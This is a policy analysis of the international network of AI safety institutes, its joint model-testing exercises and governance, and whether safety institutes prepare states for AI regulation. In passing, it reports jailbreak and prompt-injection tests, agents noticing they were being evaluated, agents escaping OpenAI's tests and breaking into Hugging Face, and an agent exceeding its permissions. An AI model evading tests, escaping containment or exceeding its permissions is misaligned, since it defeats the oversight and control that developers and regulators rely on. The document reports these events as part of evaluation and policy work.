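### Founding aims and decision-making

The network's founding members were the institutes or equivalent offices of Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities: research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, common practices for testing, shared approaches to interpreting the results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development.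 Members also wanted to suggest ways of addressing the risks. The commitments are so loose that they would be hard to break, since members "plan" or "intend" to do most of these things, often only "as appropriate".

The United States became the first chair, and members left the details of governance for discussion at the launch meeting, according to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024). In practice the Network seems to work by consensus. When participants at a later meeting couldn't agree on how flexible templates for test reports should be, the Network listed this as an open question. Any member, large or small, can presumably keep something it dislikes out of a joint text.

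The launch meeting had three topics: synthetic content (such as fake images and voices), the testing of general-purpose models, and risk assessment. NIST announced research money only for synthetic content, more than $11 million from governments and philanthropies. South Korea made the largest pledge, $7.2 million over four years. The research was meant to reduce fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse imagery, which are serious harms but not catastrophic in the sense used here.

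On the same day, the US government announced a domestic taskforce to test models for nuclear, chemical, biological and cyberattack risks. Much of that work needs secret information, so it makes sense not to share it with nine partners. But keeping this work domestic meant the Network started with the less dangerous subjects.

### Three rounds of joint testing

#### The pilot, November 2024

In the pilot, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on three public benchmarks to see whether the three teams would get the same results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) explains in *A Pilot Testing Exercise* that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal anything new about the model.

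When teams from Singapore, Britain and America first tested the same model on school mathematics problems, they measured scores of 89.9%, 94.8% and 96.4% respectively. The teams then shared their code and transcripts and traced the differences to how they had extracted the model's final answers and how much text they had let it write. Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. If a regulator had set a capability threshold of 92%, the first scores would have put the model below it in Singapore and above it in Britain and America.

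Reading comprehension scores ranged from 73.3 in Britain to 82.7 in the United States, where the testers put more work into the instructions. The American team also tested the model in fourteen languages and found that it did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

#### Languages, February 2025

One part of the second exercise covered languages. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information explained why in *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*: developers train and test models mostly in English, which may leave gaps in the safeguards for other languages. Singapore's institute led this part with Japan's, and UK AISI led a separate part on cybersecurity.

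*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the institutes' joint test of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine other languages. The prompts covered violent crime, other crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore's institute ran them on both models using its testing platform, Moonshot. A third model classified each response as acceptable or not, and human reviewers from the institutes then checked the classifications.

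On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The rates were slightly lower in most languages than in English. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable responses only about half the time. In several languages, the models warned the user but still provided some of the harmful instructions. The judge model often missed this. Its ratings differed from the human reviewers' for more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, and for about 18.9% in Japanese.

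A translated prompt doesn't always test the same thing as the original. Canada's reviewers found that a question about infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* made no sense under Canadian law, because the copyright had expired there in 2016.

This work would matter for catastrophic risk if an attacker could bypass a safeguard against biological weapons just by asking in Kiswahili. The results make that possibility worth checking but don't settle it, because the tests included no questions about biological weapons and neither model was among the most capable.

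#### Agents, July 2025

The third exercise tested agents and was the Network's largest at the time, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Singapore's institute led one part, conducted in nine languages, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were harmless but contained a hidden malicious instruction or were easy to carry out unsafely.

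Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that one model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%. An agent could fail by refusing a harmless task or using a tool incorrectly, as well as by doing something harmful. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks went wrong during execution. With only 156 tasks per language, each model's pass rate in a given language has a margin of error of up to about 8 percentage points either way, so small differences between languages could easily be due to chance.

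Two judge models' ratings differed from those of human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model and the language, and were usually too lenient. Some agents appeared to notice that they were in a simulation, a weakness UK AISI also saw a year later in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra.

UK AISI led the other part, on hacking, the topic most closely related to catastrophic risk in any of the exercises. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) reports that the AI Office ran these tests with UK AISI and the Australian institute. They gave two open models the same hacking tasks and varied the settings. Doubling the text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), led to almost no extra successes. UK AISI warned that this might not hold for more capable models,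 and its later work on computing limits suggests the warning was right. Faults in the test computers also affected 13% to 40% of the tasks the agents failed, so the scores may have been too low.

### Who set the terms

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to work out what each member did in the three exercises.

| Member | Exercises led or co-led | Exercises in which it ran models |
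|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 |

The United States did not take part in the third exercise. The counts may also understate some members' work, since the pilot report names only the three leaders and reports can omit what a participant did.

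Adan and colleagues distinguish between setting the rules of an evaluation, such as what counts as harm and how to score it, and contributing tasks or languages under someone else's rules. A member has little power over the agenda unless it can set the rules. Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, which brought risks that matter in Kenya into the test. But Singapore's institute ran the tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides.

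A lack of money can't fully explain this division, because Canada, a rich country, had a role similar to Kenya's. Singapore probably gained its influence by being willing to do the laborious parts. It wrote the instructions for reviewers, analysed the results and had a platform that could run the tests. *Singapore announces new AI safety initiatives*, by Rahmat Lim & Partners, describes the country as a co-leader of the Network's work on testing and evaluation. Another small institute could copy this approach, but probably only for a subject that no larger member wants to lead.

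### The change of name

In December 2025, members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the name change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and calls public trust vital to AI adoption. The US centre hosted the meeting and had dropped "safety" from its own name six months earlier, so it may well have wanted the change, but the British government didn't say who proposed it.

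Britain gained influence over the network's process, and the United States over the content of its work. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says that the institute, as coordinator in 2026, would lead the work of turning what members had learned into detailed guidance. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) claims that the members' preliminary consensus reflects many of the US centre's efforts, including its draft guidance on automated testing. NIST has an interest in saying so, but the members later used that draft as a basis for their own guidance.

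NIST also writes that the US centre takes part in the network to promote innovation, "reflect American values" and counter authoritarian influence. These aims don't include reducing catastrophic risk, though better measurement could still help reduce it.

Risk became less prominent on the agenda. At the launch, members agreed to build a shared approach to assessing the risks of advanced AI, and said these assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive and reproducible, among other things. In February 2026 they published eight points of agreement on how to carry out and report an evaluation well. They listed as an open question whether evaluators should use "risk models", explicit accounts of how what they measure could lead to real harm. A regulator needs such an account to know whether a high score on a chemistry test is a reason to stop a release.

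Joint testing may have dropped off the agenda too. By October 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no joint exercise published after the one in July 2025. This would be a particular loss for small members, because they made their largest contributions through these exercises.

The Network may have adopted its new focus to keep the United States involved. A week after the launch, Hersey (2024) asked in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* whether concerns about the US institute's future would hamper cooperation. If the United States had left, the Network would have lost the member whose government has the most leverage over developers. Institutes can still test for dangerous capabilities under the heading of measurement, as UK AISI does.

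One of the eight points is that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently depending on where people use a system. This is the clearest sign of Singapore's choice of subject in a text that all the members accepted. The network kept the subject when it changed its name, probably because it is uncontroversial and helps companies sell their models abroad.

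### The best-practice document of 2026

The members finished their first best-practice document around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) is for third-party evaluators, such as firms that test models for businesses and governments. It covers tests that software grades, often with another language model as the judge.

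Evaluators should start by defining what they want to learn, then choose existing tests that measure it, try to bring out the model's full abilities, and check the results for errors. Some of this advice matches problems that arose in the joint exercises. Evaluators should compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample, because judge models make mistakes. They should score every model in the same way, but may adapt the instructions to each model if they want to measure its best performance.

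The document leaves out most of the tests that matter for catastrophic risk:

- attempts to break a model's safeguards
- tests of agents that use tools or work on long tasks, apart from some practices that also apply to them
- tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, for example to deceive its users
- studies of how much a model helps people do something, such as a task in a laboratory
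- assessments that need an expert to judge whether a model works at a professional level

The members had a practical reason for this, since new evaluators will probably start with automated tests and the document refers them to other guidance on some of the harder kinds of test. AISI reports that the members will next work on common problems in evaluation, especially in tests of agents, so the gap may shrink.

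The document draws on Singapore's work in small ways. The members recommend Singapore's Moonshot and UK AISI's Inspect as sources of ready-made tests, and they refer to a guide by Singapore's IMDA for testing applications. Singapore's institute also wrote the separate paper on testing whole AI systems, which answered one of the open questions from February. The EU AI Office's safety unit contributed to the same series of papers, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, so part of at least one regulator was involved in the discussion.

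Australia's government published the guidance for its own evaluators on 24 July (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, 2026). Publication helps the advice spread, but nobody has to follow it.

### India and China

India and China were not founding members, and neither is on the member list that the Network published in July 2026. India has its own institute, and the Network planned to meet at the AI Impact Summit that India hosted in February 2026. India is therefore a partner to some extent, but it does not take part in agreeing the joint texts as members do.

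India's absence weakens the tests. The third exercise included Hindi and Telugu, and Adan and colleagues point out that these were among the languages in which the judge models were least reliable. An Indian institute could supply many more reviewers, and tasks based on how people in India use AI. India could offer these in exchange for a seat, much as Singapore offered its platform.

China would be harder to include, because an American government that takes part in the Network to counter "authoritarian influence" is unlikely to welcome it as a member. The Network's methods are public, so Chinese developers and researchers can use them. But a safeguard that becomes normal practice among developers in member countries will do less good if Chinese companies release equally capable models without it.

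### Efforts outside the Network

Singapore has also tried to set the agenda in other groups. In 2025 a conference it hosted produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes this as a living document that is still open to comments from researchers worldwide. A list of priorities can affect risk if scientists or their funders change what they work on. Such changes take years and are hard to trace to the list, because researchers who work on a listed problem might have chosen it anyway.

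In October 2026, Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed something more concrete, an international pilot for incident reporting. He did so at an online meeting of leaders that Norway and Finland hosted, which involved the European Commission and 22 countries. In September, Singapore, 21 other countries and the Commission had signed a declaration calling for frontier AI to remain under human control.

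AsiaOne reports that Wong compared the idea to aviation, where countries study accidents and near misses to prevent others. He said most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also see serious failures. Many of these failures cause no harm and may not fall under existing reporting rules. Interested countries would first agree on categories of incidents and what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely. They would consider a wider system only after testing this one.

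The proposal suits a country without frontier developers because it doesn't depend entirely on the companies. A Singaporean bank whose AI agent exceeded its permissions could report this whether or not the developer wanted it to. If banks in three other countries reported the same behaviour, regulators could see a pattern that no single customer could. But reports from users wouldn't cover failures inside a developer, such as the escape of agents from OpenAI's tests in July. Developers would have to volunteer those, or a government with the legal power to demand them would have to do so and agree to share them. Aviation investigators can usually compel evidence, so the comparison with them slightly overstates what the pilot scheme could do.

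Wong also suggested that small groups of interested countries should lead particular tasks and build on existing work. This would avoid waiting for everyone to agree and let a small country choose the first subject.

Australia and Singapore, which issued a joint declaration in November 2026, are an example of such a small group. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reports that the two prime ministers agreed to share knowledge about evaluating and certifying models, develop ways to detect and reduce risks, and promote international standards. Certification would go further than the Network's advice, because a buyer or regulator could refuse a model that lacked a certificate. So far, the two governments have promised only to exchange knowledge about it. The partnership does have some earlier technical work to build on, since Australia had already run models in two joint exercises that Singapore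 helped lead.

### Whether a partner with power has acted

The exercises changed how the institutes test. Singapore corrected its code during the pilot. In the third exercise, the testers responded to feedback on the previous round by using two judge models instead of one and keeping the judges' verdicts separate from the reviewers' main worksheet. These improvements are useful, but they concern the institutes' own work.

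The Network is much harder to connect with a change to a rule or a model release. In their accounts of the exercises and the guidance, NIST and UK AISI describe lessons about testing but don't credit the Network with a new requirement for developers or a delayed model. Vij and colleagues suggest that developers train and test their models with material in more languages, but they don't report that any developer has done so. They also acknowledge that developers may already have known about some of the problems.

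Documented influence runs mostly from the United States to the network. The US centre did not take part in the third exercise, but its draft guidance became a basis for the members' document. The White House's request in September 2026 to withhold new models from UK AISI suggests that shared membership of the network matters little when national security is involved.

The EU AI Office is a more promising partner. It ran hacking tests with the British and Australian institutes a year before its enforcement powers began, so at least some of its staff have practised the kind of testing they may now have to check. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cites the requirement in the EU's code of practice that model evaluations be valid and reproducible, but that requirement already existed. Better evidence of the network's influence would be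 the office rejecting a developer's test because it fell short of a method the members had agreed on. The office had held its enforcement powers for only four months by early December 2026, so it is too soon to expect many such cases.

Decent evidence suggests that the Network spreads skill. South Korea, France and the EU AI Office have no recorded model runs in the February 2025 exercise, but all three ran models in July. An institute that can run its own tests depends less on British or American results, which would help if access to those results became less reliable.

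There is also good evidence that the Network follows its largest members when it writes common positions. Its name changed in the same direction as the American centre's, and its guidance builds on an American draft that a British coordinator helped turn into a shared text. Singapore's influence was strongest over what to test and weakest over the purpose of testing. This division of labour is poorly suited to reducing catastrophic risk, because the members best placed to raise the most dangerous subjects prefer to handle them at home.

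A small institute could still combine its strengths with the AI Office's powers. For example, the institutes of Singapore and Kenya, which already have the language skills and two rounds of experience, could develop a way to test whether safeguards against biological misuse hold in languages other than English, without publishing any dangerous prompts. The AI Office could then use its legal authority to ask every developer that sells a frontier model in Europe for its results on this test.

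## Building expertise for a future regulator

The EU AI Office has the legal authority to demand a developer's test results, but it also needs staff who can tell a good test from a bad one. A parliament can pass an emergency law within weeks of a disaster, but assembling a team that can test advanced models takes years. A state that might suddenly need binding rules therefore has reason to build expertise before it legislates, and an institute is one place to build it. The benefit is option value, which here means the value today of being able to act quickly later if necessary.

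For this to reduce catastrophic risk, four premises have to hold:

- There is a real chance that the state will eventually regulate frontier developers.
- The institute's people, methods and records reach whoever does the regulating.
- They are still up to date when that happens.
- The institute doesn't make regulation much less likely in the meantime.

Britain is the best test because it set up a large institute in 2023 and, in 2024, elected a government that had promised binding rules. By December 2026 it had the experts, but the rules were still not in place. Two older cases, in medicines and food, show that a handover to a regulator can work well once a law exists.

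### Adviser or regulator

The argument appears in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), which the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, produced with people from industry, academia and civil society. The paper held that the models of the time posed risks too small to justify restrictive rules. But nobody knew what later models would be able to do, so it called for the first AI bill to build regulatory capacity and improve the science of testing.

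A future regulator can gain an institute's expertise in two ways. A statute can give the institute regulatory powers, so that the new regulator already has staff, test software and contacts. Or the institute can advise a separate regulator, which makes the decisions and defends them in court.

Turning the institute into the regulator probably saves more time than setting up a separate one, but a good testing team lacks much of what a regulator needs, such as inspectors, lawyers and a procedure for appeals. A separate regulator has to hire more people and learn what to ask the institute for, but keeping the two apart may make it easier for the institute to stay on good terms with developers.

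### The arithmetic

Preparing for a future regulator could make one less likely if the institute's existence makes legislators feel that they can wait. Let *p* be the chance that the state creates a regulator if there is no institute, and *d* the amount by which the institute lowers that chance. *B* is the value of an unprepared regulator, *G* the extra value of a prepared one, and *C* the cost of the institute.

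Without an institute, the expected value of future regulation is *pB*. With one, the chance of a regulator is *p* − *d* and the regulator is worth *B* + *G*, so the expected value is (*p* − *d*)(*B* + *G*) − *C*. Subtracting the first from the second gives the net value of the institute:

(*p* − *d*)*G* − *dB* − *C*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *p* is 0.4, *B* is 60 and *G* is 9. A competent regulator might prevent harm worth 6 units a year, so *B* represents ten years of competent work. *G* represents the year and a half that a new regulator would spend learning the job without preparation.

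If the institute has no effect on the chance of regulation, it is worth 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, ignoring its cost. If it lowers the chance by 0.05, it is worth only 0.35 × 9 − 0.05 × 60 = 0.15. The value turns negative once the reduction, *d*, exceeds 3.6 / 69, or about 0.052. An institute that cut the chance of a regulator from 40% to 34% would do more harm than good by this route, because having a regulator at all matters much more in this example than having a prepared one.

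| Assumptions | Largest *d* before the net value turns negative |
|---|---|
| *p* = 0.4, *B* = 60, *G* = 9, *C* = 0 | 0.052 |
| The same, but preparation is worth more (*G* = 30) | 0.133 |
| The same, but preparation has lost two-thirds of its value (*G* = 3) | 0.019 |
| The same, but the institute costs 1.5 | 0.030 |
| The same, but a regulator is unlikely (*p* = 0.1) | 0.013 |

When the cost is zero, the break-even point as a share of *p* is *G* / (*B* + *G*), or 13% with the original numbers. A state can then ask whether its institute lowers the chance of a regulator by more than about an eighth, without knowing what that chance is.

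An institute's warnings may also persuade legislators to act, which would make *d* negative. At *d* = −0.05, the net value is 0.45 × 9 + 0.05 × 60 = 7.05, about twice the value of preparation alone.

The formula covers only the value of preparing for regulation, so an institute whose *d* is above the break-even point might still be worthwhile for its private testing or published findings. The formula also treats *B* as positive. If an unprepared regulator would make things worse, for example by demanding useless tests that take developers' staff away from useful ones, preparation is much more valuable.

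### How preparation loses value

*G* shrinks when staff leave, because much of what they know isn't written down. It also shrinks as the institute's methods become outdated. Suppose an institute loses 30% of its useful knowledge each year and doesn't replace it. After three years, 34% remains, and the *G* in the example has fallen from 9 to about 3. The institute would then do net harm if it lowered the chance of regulation by more than about 0.02.

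Both problems have already occurred. The US centre lost two directors within months in 2026, and UK AISI had to replace its spring hacking simulations because they could no longer distinguish between the best models. Methods become outdated faster when testers lose access to models, because they can't learn how to examine a model they haven't seen. The American request in September that developers withhold new models from UK AISI therefore threatened Britain's future regulator as well as that month's tests. The White House dropped the request after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*.

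So to maintain its expertise, a state has to keep paying to hire staff and test new models until it legislates, and *C* grows with every year of delay. If the institute in the example cost 0.3 units a year, waiting five years would cost 1.5 units, more than 40% of the maximum benefit.

Some of that money pays for work the state can use immediately, whether or not it ever creates a regulator. For example, UK AISI is working with the National Cyber Security Centre and a government department on ways to contain AI agents that get out of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

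Britain has allocated far more to UK AISI than to the bodies that might have to enforce rules. The Tony Blair Institute's paper puts the figures at £400 million for UK AISI until the end of the decade and £10 million to improve existing regulators' capabilities. The £400 million works out at roughly £67 million a year, which fits the Associated Press's comparison of the British and American budgets much better than a total of £100 million would. The 40 to 1 ratio makes sense if UK AISI will share its staff and tools with the regulators, but otherwise they won't have enough expertise to use its knowledge.

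### Britain's promised law

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech (Rough, 2026, *AI safety*, House of Commons Library). Media reports at the time said the planned bill would make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers.

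In January 2025 the government told a parliamentary committee that it agreed AI-specific legislation was needed. It promised to consult on its proposals shortly and to give the institute a statutory basis, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). The government said the statute was meant to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, so ministers evidently wanted the institute to advise rather than regulate.

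The consultation was then delayed, and a witness told another committee, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that it was rumoured to have moved to the following year. The witness also expected the bill to be very narrow, because the government had said it would deal with "tomorrow's models, not today's". By September 2026 there was still no bill and no progress under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but Rough found in October that they hadn't used this power.

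IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports that Narayan said in August that Britain was willing to regulate if voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public. That is the option-value argument in practice, but he didn't say what would count as failure. Without a stated trigger, such as a developer refusing access to a major model or concealing a serious incident, a government can keep postponing regulation.

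Events soon tested the policy. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and in September UK AISI had to do without Claude Mythos 5.1. That month Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed giving the state a last-resort power to order an emergency shutdown of a malfunctioning model. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports that the government rejected the idea. A spokesperson argued that blocking a model in Britain wouldn't stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere, and cited UK AISI's work as part of the government's preferred approach. Ministers may have been relying on the institute as a substitute for new powers, or they may have thought that this power wouldn't work.

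In the summer of 2026, Britain came close to suddenly needing rules. It had a strong technical team, which Narayan put at more than a hundred experts, but no published bill to put before Parliament. An institute can prepare tests and suggest thresholds, but somebody else has to draft the offences, penalties and rights of appeal, which also takes a long time. UK AISI has been supplying only part of *G* in the formula.

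In a speech on 12 October, Narayan compared the present with the 1830s, when Parliament's laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. The Factory Act of 1833 then created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. This is a good argument that laws need expert staff, but it doesn't support building expertise before granting legal powers, because the same Act gave the inspectors powers to enter mills.

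### The plan to amend the cyber bill

In the same speech, Narayan announced plans to change the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the amendments would cover reporting of serious incidents and near misses, review of serious AI incidents, and AI risks to essential services. LBC reports more cautiously that the government would "explore strengthening" parts of the bill.

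Amending an existing bill is much quicker than starting a new one, but most of the duties would probably fall on hospitals, utilities, data centres and their suppliers. A hospital might have to report an attack by an AI agent, while the agent's developer could still release its next model without testing it.

UK AISI's experience could still be useful to a future regulator. Neal Swaelens, the head of a security company, told Infosecurity Magazine that reporting rules would depend on which organisations they covered and how the law defined "frontier" and "incident". He also wanted organisations to monitor what agents do as they run, because they can't report incidents they haven't noticed. UK AISI learned this in July, when its security team spotted unusual data leaving its test systems.

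About a dozen regulators oversee the existing rules on network security, so changing this bill would leave UK AISI helping a dozen bodies with different levels of technical skill, rather than advising a single regulator or becoming the regulator itself. The Tony Blair Institute's paper had already suggested that existing regulators could share the institute's tools, information and staff. That would cost less than creating an AI team in every regulator, but it would take testers away from work on new models.

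### *Guardrails for growth*

The most detailed British proposal so far comes from the House of Commons committee chaired by Liam Byrne. It began its hearings on 13 October with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then heard from representatives of four developers, and then from UK AISI and senior officials (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The committee published its report, HC 689, five weeks later.

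The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements:

1. No definitions of acceptable harms or risk thresholds.
2. No statutory powers to get access to models.
3. No independent verification of developers' safety claims.
4. Too few controls on training, containment and the use of models inside companies.
5. No requirement for evidence of safety before release.
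6. No mandatory reporting of incidents.
7. No power to restrict or halt deployment.
8. Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open-weight models.
9. Inadequate rules on liability and compensation.
10. Too little protection for whistleblowers.

An institute's expertise is most useful for the third, fourth, fifth and eighth gaps, which require someone to judge whether a test or safeguard is any good. It can also supply evidence for risk thresholds. The other gaps mainly need legislation, and three years of testing models does little to prepare an institute to write rules on liability or whistleblowing.

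The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Under the proposal, as summarised by the Society for Computers and Law, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, UK AISI would provide technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the requirements. The regulator could demand independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators meaningful access, and significant changes to a system would trigger a new assessment.

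Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but also that they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The committee's conclusion that somebody else should check is reasonable even if the developers are sincere. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* also called for a single AI regulator, partly because existing regulators can't test a system before release or prevent its release.

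Statutory access would be valuable even without the rest of the package. It would give evaluators the power to require information from developers and make their expertise less dependent on developers' goodwill. They would still be exposed to American export restrictions.

A new regulator would also compete with UK AISI for staff. The easiest people for it to recruit would be those who already work on AI safety in government, so staffing the regulator could weaken UK AISI. The committee says that UK AISI's access to talent must be protected and strengthened, but whether the two bodies shared expertise or took it from each other would depend largely on pay and secondments.

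The government had not published a reply to the report by early December. Governments normally answer select committee reports within two months, so a reply is due around mid-January 2027.

Burnham's appearance before the Liaison Committee (a group of committee chairs) on 30 November gives some idea of the government's thinking. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he called for international agreement that humans should control AI, that developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and that independent experts should check how developers manage those risks. These proposals overlap with several of the gaps the committee identified. But he asked companies to cooperate and offered them UK AISI's help with evaluation, rather than imposing duties on them in the UK.

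As an adviser, UK AISI has influenced what the prime minister says and how he organises his government, but its advice has not yet produced a binding rule for developers. Burnham read parts of its letter aloud to the MPs, including its warning that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* adds that colleagues had to persuade him to put an AI minister in the Cabinet, and that he credited Narayan with greatly improving the government's understanding of AI. Technical advice apparently had more effect once a senior politician was there to pass it on.

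### Legislating first in Europe and South Korea

The EU wrote the AI Act and set up the AI Office at about the same time. The European Commission created the office in early 2024 inside its digital policy department, moved in officials who already worked on AI, and advertised for technology specialists, lawyers and others. It planned for about 140 staff. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but the office couldn't enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026.

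Those two years gave the office time to recruit and developers time to prepare. A delayed start date therefore provides much of the benefit of an institute without the risk that preparation replaces legislation, because the law has already passed (*d* is zero in the formula). But nobody can enforce the rules during the delay, and hiring can still run late.

Legislators who act before they have much expertise may also choose the wrong rules. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. That threshold may become a poor guide as developers learn to build more capable models with less computing, so the Act lets the Commission change it. The Tony Blair Institute's paper recommended that Britain similarly leave technical details, such as thresholds and reporting formats, to bodies that can revise them.

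South Korea put the adviser role into law. Its AI Basic Act gives the institute tasks such as analysing risks, developing evaluation criteria and methods, and researching safety technology and standards. The institute also supports the safety duties that the Act places on developers of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power. Those developers must identify and reduce risks and send the results to the science ministry.

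The National Assembly passed the Act a month after the institute opened, so the institute can hardly have made the Act less likely. The Act took effect in January 2026, which gave the institute more than a year to prepare. Whether that preparation was useful will depend on how much the ministry relies on the institute's methods when it inspects a company. There may be little evidence of this until the grace period on fines ends, in 2027 at the earliest.

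### Two voluntary bodies that came before a law

#### The Committee on Safety of Drugs

In the early 1960s, doctors discovered that thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. British law did not require companies to show that a new medicine was safe before selling it. In 1963 the health ministers set up the Committee on Safety of Drugs, chaired by Sir Derrick Dunlop, to review new medicines.

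The committee had no legal powers, but the main trade associations promised that their members would not test a new drug on patients or sell it against the committee's advice. It examined evidence on toxicity and clinical trials, and from 1964 it asked doctors to report suspected side effects on yellow cards.

The Medicines Act 1968 replaced this arrangement with compulsory licences, which came into effect in 1971. The committee's successor, the Committee on Safety of Medicines, took over the expert review of new drugs and the Yellow Card scheme, which Britain still uses. Dunlop became the first chairman of the Medicines Commission, an advisory body under the Act, and Bill Inman, the doctor who ran the Yellow Card scheme, kept running it under the new committee.

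Health ministers were the licensing authority and the successor committee advised them, much as the Commons committee now proposes that UK AISI should advise a separate regulator. Ministers had also presented the voluntary system as interim until Parliament could legislate, which made it harder to treat as a permanent alternative. Even so, eight years passed between the original committee's creation and the first compulsory licences.

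#### The US Bureau of Chemistry

The Bureau of Chemistry, part of the US Department of Agriculture, studied adulterated food for more than two decades under its chief chemist, Harvey Wiley, before it became an enforcer. During that time it had no general power over American producers. From 1902 Wiley fed preservatives such as borax to volunteers, whom newspapers called the "Poison Squad", and recorded the effects on their health.

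Wiley also campaigned for a federal law, alongside women's clubs, state officials and journalists. Congress passed the Pure Food and Drugs Act in June 1906, a few months after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* caused an outcry over conditions in meatpacking. The Act gave the bureau the job of examining food and drug samples. If it found a violation, the Secretary of Agriculture referred the case to federal prosecutors.

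The bureau passed on its laboratories, chemists, methods of analysis and chief, which is nearly everything that preparation can provide. The law came into force on 1 January 1907, six months after Congress passed it. That would have been far harder if the government had first had to build a laboratory. The bureau's enforcement work later went to the agency that became the Food and Drug Administration. Wiley's campaign probably also made the law more likely, so *d* may have been negative in this case.

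These examples are favourable because a law followed in both, so they can't show how often voluntary bodies lead to statutory ones. Their expertise was also more durable than UK AISI's is likely to be. A chemical test for borax still worked years later, while a hacking simulation can become too easy within months. In both cases, a public scandal did much to create the demand for legislation, which the experts then helped put into practice.

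### Whether an adviser can also enforce

The Tony Blair Institute's paper argues that UK AISI should never become a regulator, because that would undermine its position as a trusted technical body. Companies show testers unfinished safeguards and switch off protective layers partly because they expect help rather than a fine. If the testers could punish them, companies might disclose only what the law required.

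The paper offers the National Data Guardian as a model. This British official has statutory independence and issues guidance on the use of health data, while a separate body, the Information Commissioner's Office, has the enforcement powers. The paper also warns against repeating what happened to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The government intended to make the centre independent but never did, and it became less effective as a result. The paper's worry is reasonable, even though people from industry helped write it and companies have an interest in keeping their testers from becoming their regulators.

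The Bureau of Chemistry had a related problem after 1906, when Wiley was both judging the safety of preservatives and pursuing companies that used them. Manufacturers disputed his science, and in 1908 President Theodore Roosevelt's administration appointed a separate board of scientists to review it. The board found that small amounts of sodium benzoate, a preservative Wiley opposed, were not harmful. People had reason to wonder whether Wiley's views on enforcement had influenced his scientific conclusions, or whether the board had been too sympathetic to industry.

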